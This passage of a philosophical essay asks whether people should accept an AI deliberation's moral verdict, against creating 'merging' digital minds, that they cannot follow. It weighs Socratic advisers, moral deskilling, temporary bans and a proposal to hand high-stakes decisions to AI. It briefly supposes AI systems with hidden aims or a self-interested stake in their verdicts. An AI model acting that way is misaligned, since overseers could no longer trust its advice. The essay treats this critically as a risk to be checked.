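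A checker could also help in part with the argument about merging minds. If the millions of pages depended on a dozen moral premises that Nadia could understand, she could decide whether she accepted those and leave the deduction to the checker. But people often dispute the moral premises themselves, whereas mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms. The argument might assume, for instance, that a mind's consent counts for little if its designers made it consent, and the checker couldn't determine whether that was true.

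Much moral reasoning also isn't deductive. Someone may give up a principle because it has an absurd result in one case, then change her mind about another case to fit the new principle, and logic alone doesn't determine whether to revise the principle or the judgment about the case. Galatolo and colleagues point out that methods for translating arguments into logic require premises and conclusions that correspond clearly to formulas, which moral reasoning often lacks. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt thinks conceptual research on AI safety is harder to automate than experiments because it has no verifiable sign of progress.

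### Telling Nadia or showing her

Nadia might still understand part of the reasoning. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, apply Hills's distinction between transmission and propagation to AI advisers. They call an adviser an authority machine if it gives moral advice for people to take at face value, and an inspiration machine if it gives people something to think about so that they can make up their own minds.

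Their preferred design is a "Socratic" adviser, which the philosophers Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020. It asks people why they hold a view, points out contradictions and checks their factual claims. It might ask Nadia whether she would agree to merge with a thousand strangers tonight. If she wouldn't, it could ask why the minds' cheerful attitude settles the matter when the company designed them to have it.

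Inspiration has a big advantage when nobody can verify the source. In one of the paper's examples, Rahij likes to joke that his colleague Sonja has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a mistake. Rahij wasn't sincere and knew nothing about her draft, but that doesn't matter, because she found the mistake herself. Similarly, Nadia can learn from a good question even if the AI system is unreliable and its output isn't testimony.

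But Landes and colleagues acknowledge that people can learn by inspiration only as much as their "patience, knowledge, and abilities" allow. How serious this limit is depends on why Nadia can't follow the deliberation. If it is only too long, a thousand philosophers could each study a part of it, though none of them would understand the whole. If it uses unfamiliar concepts, she might learn them over several years. If the reasons are beyond any human mind, she won't grasp all of them, however many questions she asks.

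Nadia could still grasp something. Landes and colleagues cite a study in which professional Go players improved after watching AI programs play. The players presumably couldn't follow all the programs' calculations, but they learned new strategies. Nadia might similarly come to see that designed consent is weak evidence that someone hasn't been wronged, even if this is only a small part of the AI's argument.

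A simplified explanation might also convince her even if it is nothing like the real reason. Someone could test this by asking her to predict the AI's verdicts on new cases, such as minds that merge once a century, minds free to dislike merging, or people who want to pool their memories through brain implants. If she gets about half of the yes-or-no answers right, she has learned nothing useful. If she gets 80% right over many cases, she has probably grasped something about how the AI reasons. She still might not understand why creating merging minds is wrong, because people can also learn to predict the verdicts of someone whose moral reasoning is bad.

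### Losing moral skill

People who let an authority machine do their moral thinking may get worse at doing it themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling, and Landes and colleagues compare it to what happens when people always navigate by GPS. If the machine stopped working, its users would be no better at moral judgment than before, and might be worse. The comparison is only suggestive, because the study they cite is about spatial memory and they offer no comparable evidence about moral judgment.

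Handing over every hard moral question could deprive people of practice, though accepting one verdict about merging minds hardly would. The danger is greater with AI because people need moral skill to test the AI systems. Somebody has to mark the answers, notice that condemning the theatre was a mistake, and decide whether the premises are plausible. A public that had lost its moral skill would struggle to notice when a new AI system was worse than the old one. Lange makes a similar point about doctors, who may lose the ability to challenge a diagnostic system if they always defer to it.

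Inspiration machines are supposed to prevent this, but whether they do depends on how people use them. Thinking through a moral question is tiring, and Landes and colleagues admit that people expect digital assistants to make life easier. An adviser also has to seem worth listening to without seeming to have the final word. In the 2026 experiments, people moved towards a chatbot's bare recommendation and mostly said it hadn't affected them, so many users might treat an inspiration machine as an authority without noticing.

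### Credit and concern

Most people would never have created a digital mind anyway, so they earn no particular credit for not creating merging minds. Moral worth is mainly a question for those who give something up, such as the managers who abandon the project. On Johnson King's account, they deserve credit if they are trying to act rightly and succeed, but on Hills's account they don't, because they can't act for reasons they don't grasp.

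The managers might still do better than Ron, who asked his rabbi about killing Tamara and showed no concern for her life. If they care what happens to digital minds, and merging those minds is wrong because of what it does to them, the managers care about roughly the right thing even though they can't see what the harm is. But if the wrongness depends on a value no human has ever thought of, they can't care about it even roughly.

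The problem for character is similar. Torges distinguishes learning, which makes people's beliefs more accurate, from becoming, which changes what they value. AI can greatly speed up learning, but he argues that people don't change their values just because someone tells them where reflection would lead. If an AI system told him that after enough reflection he would want to maximise a particular crystalline structure, he still wouldn't want to. He thinks people usually have to come to care about moral truths for themselves, even if those truths are objective.

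So Nadia could firmly believe that it is wrong to create merging minds and feel nothing when she heard that someone had made a million of them. That lack of feeling would make a ban fragile, since people uphold laws against theft partly because theft makes them angry. Children who grew up with the ban might come to find merging minds repulsive, but only out of habit, like the people in Knutzen's imaginary society who shun anyone who doesn't hop at the bus stop.

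Torges's argument is convincing about bare verdicts, but less so about the new moral experiences that MacAskill hoped AI systems might create. If Nadia could experience the last hour before a merger, she might come to care in an afternoon, much as Orwell suddenly saw what was wrong with an execution. But whoever designed the experience could probably make her care about other things just as easily, whether or not they mattered.

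### Acting without believing

The public could also act on the verdict without believing it. A parliament might ban merging minds for five years and say openly that an AI deliberation with a good record had condemned the practice, though nobody yet understood why. Members who voted for the ban would be reporting the AI's conclusion and taking a precaution, so they wouldn't have to assert that merging minds is wrong. When the ban expired, they would have to reconsider the question. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes something similar on a larger scale, a temporary constitution that people would renegotiate after a year.

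The parliament could pass the ban even if it thought the AI systems were probably mistaken, just as Enoch's narrator could vote against a war while doubting that it was unjust. This makes most sense when people lose little by refraining and can change their minds later. If the worry turns out to be baseless, they can still create merging minds in five years, but they may have no decent way to undo creating them now. The case for a ban would be weaker if merging minds could cure a common disease in the meantime.

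If the AI systems had concluded that people must create a trillion merging minds, it would be much harder to justify acting on that conclusion without believing it. Creating the minds would use enormous resources, and reversing the decision might mean destroying a trillion minds. A sensible public would therefore need much stronger evidence before carrying out a strange new duty than before accepting a temporary prohibition.

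Even a temporary ban needs penalties. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that some decisions would be unjust if a non-human system made them, even if human experts agreed with the result. Susienka thinks that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take ownership of the decision. Members of parliament could take some ownership of the ban, since they would vote for it and answer to the public. But if a court sent an engineer to prison for making merging minds, nobody could tell her why what she had done was wrong. Refusing licences or imposing fines would be easier to justify. Susienka's argument protects the engineer better than it protects the digital minds, whose lives are also at stake and who gain nothing from having a human decide to create them.

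### The case for accepting

The best reason to accept the verdict is that the public's failure to understand it could seriously harm others. If creating merging minds is wrong because it wrongs the minds themselves, every day of delay may wrong thousands more of them. They can't vote, and their designers have made them so that they won't complain. Other people would profit from inexpensive, contented workers, so the fact that those people see nothing wrong is weak evidence that the practice is acceptable, just as slave traders' approval was weak evidence that slavery was acceptable.

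Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues much more broadly in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions. Adelstein expects them to become more virtuous and better at reasoning than people, and fast enough to cope with rapid technological change. Adelstein also thinks that most of the future's potential value depends on getting hard moral questions right. For example, philosophers still disagree about whether adding more happy lives to the world is always better, and the best future on one view could be terrible on another.

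Adelstein wouldn't hand over most critical decisions to AI yet. People would first need strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims, and signs that they were good at philosophy, had stable preferences, and would revise their values in response to good reasons. The systems would also need a good record on less important decisions. People would then consult AI for a period while still making the most important decisions themselves. These conditions make the proposal far more reasonable than trusting whichever AI system is available.

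The weakest part of Bentham's Bulldog's proposal is the test of philosophical ability, which is to ask professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers could judge this from arguments they can follow, but they can't follow the argument about merging minds.

Bentham's Bulldog argues for giving AI systems power instead of just asking them for advice, partly because he thinks people might not believe their moral testimony and often wouldn't act on it if they did. He compares giving them power to electing representatives, but voters can question their representatives and vote them out, and a public that gave up its power permanently could do neither. Accepting an AI's verdict about merging minds is a much smaller step, because the public can still reconsider.

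### The case for refusing

The best reason not to accept an AI's moral conclusions is that the public, like Melanie with an unconventional adviser, couldn't tell a profound insight from a subtle mistake, even by following the argument.

The AI systems, or the people who control them, may also have an interest in the answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill says that he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and that a handful of companies currently decide how those systems use their discretion. A company that sells a rival kind of digital worker would profit from a ban on merging minds. The AI systems might also have a stake if they are digital minds.

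Torges adds that people have to choose which AI system to trust. Different ways of reflecting may lead to different values, and he thinks no single way is authoritative. A system that extends Nadia's present values might approve of merging minds, while one free to revise them might not. An AI system can tell her what each would conclude, but she still has to decide which one to trust.

A moral realist could answer that good methods should tend to agree if there is a fact to find. MacAskill similarly said of the long reflection that if well-informed people reflected for long enough and still didn't converge, he would be more doubtful that there is a moral fact at all.

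A cautious public could therefore ask rival companies and several countries to run separate deliberations, using systems with different training data and different moral starting points. If nearly all the systems condemned merging minds, they might still share an error, but commercial interest would be a much less likely explanation for their agreement. If they split evenly, the public would have little reason to believe any of them.

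Until the public has evidence like this, it can reasonably decline to believe that creating merging minds is wrong. That doesn't make it safe to create them, because anyone who does is trusting the human judgment that merging minds are harmless, and nobody has validated that judgment either.
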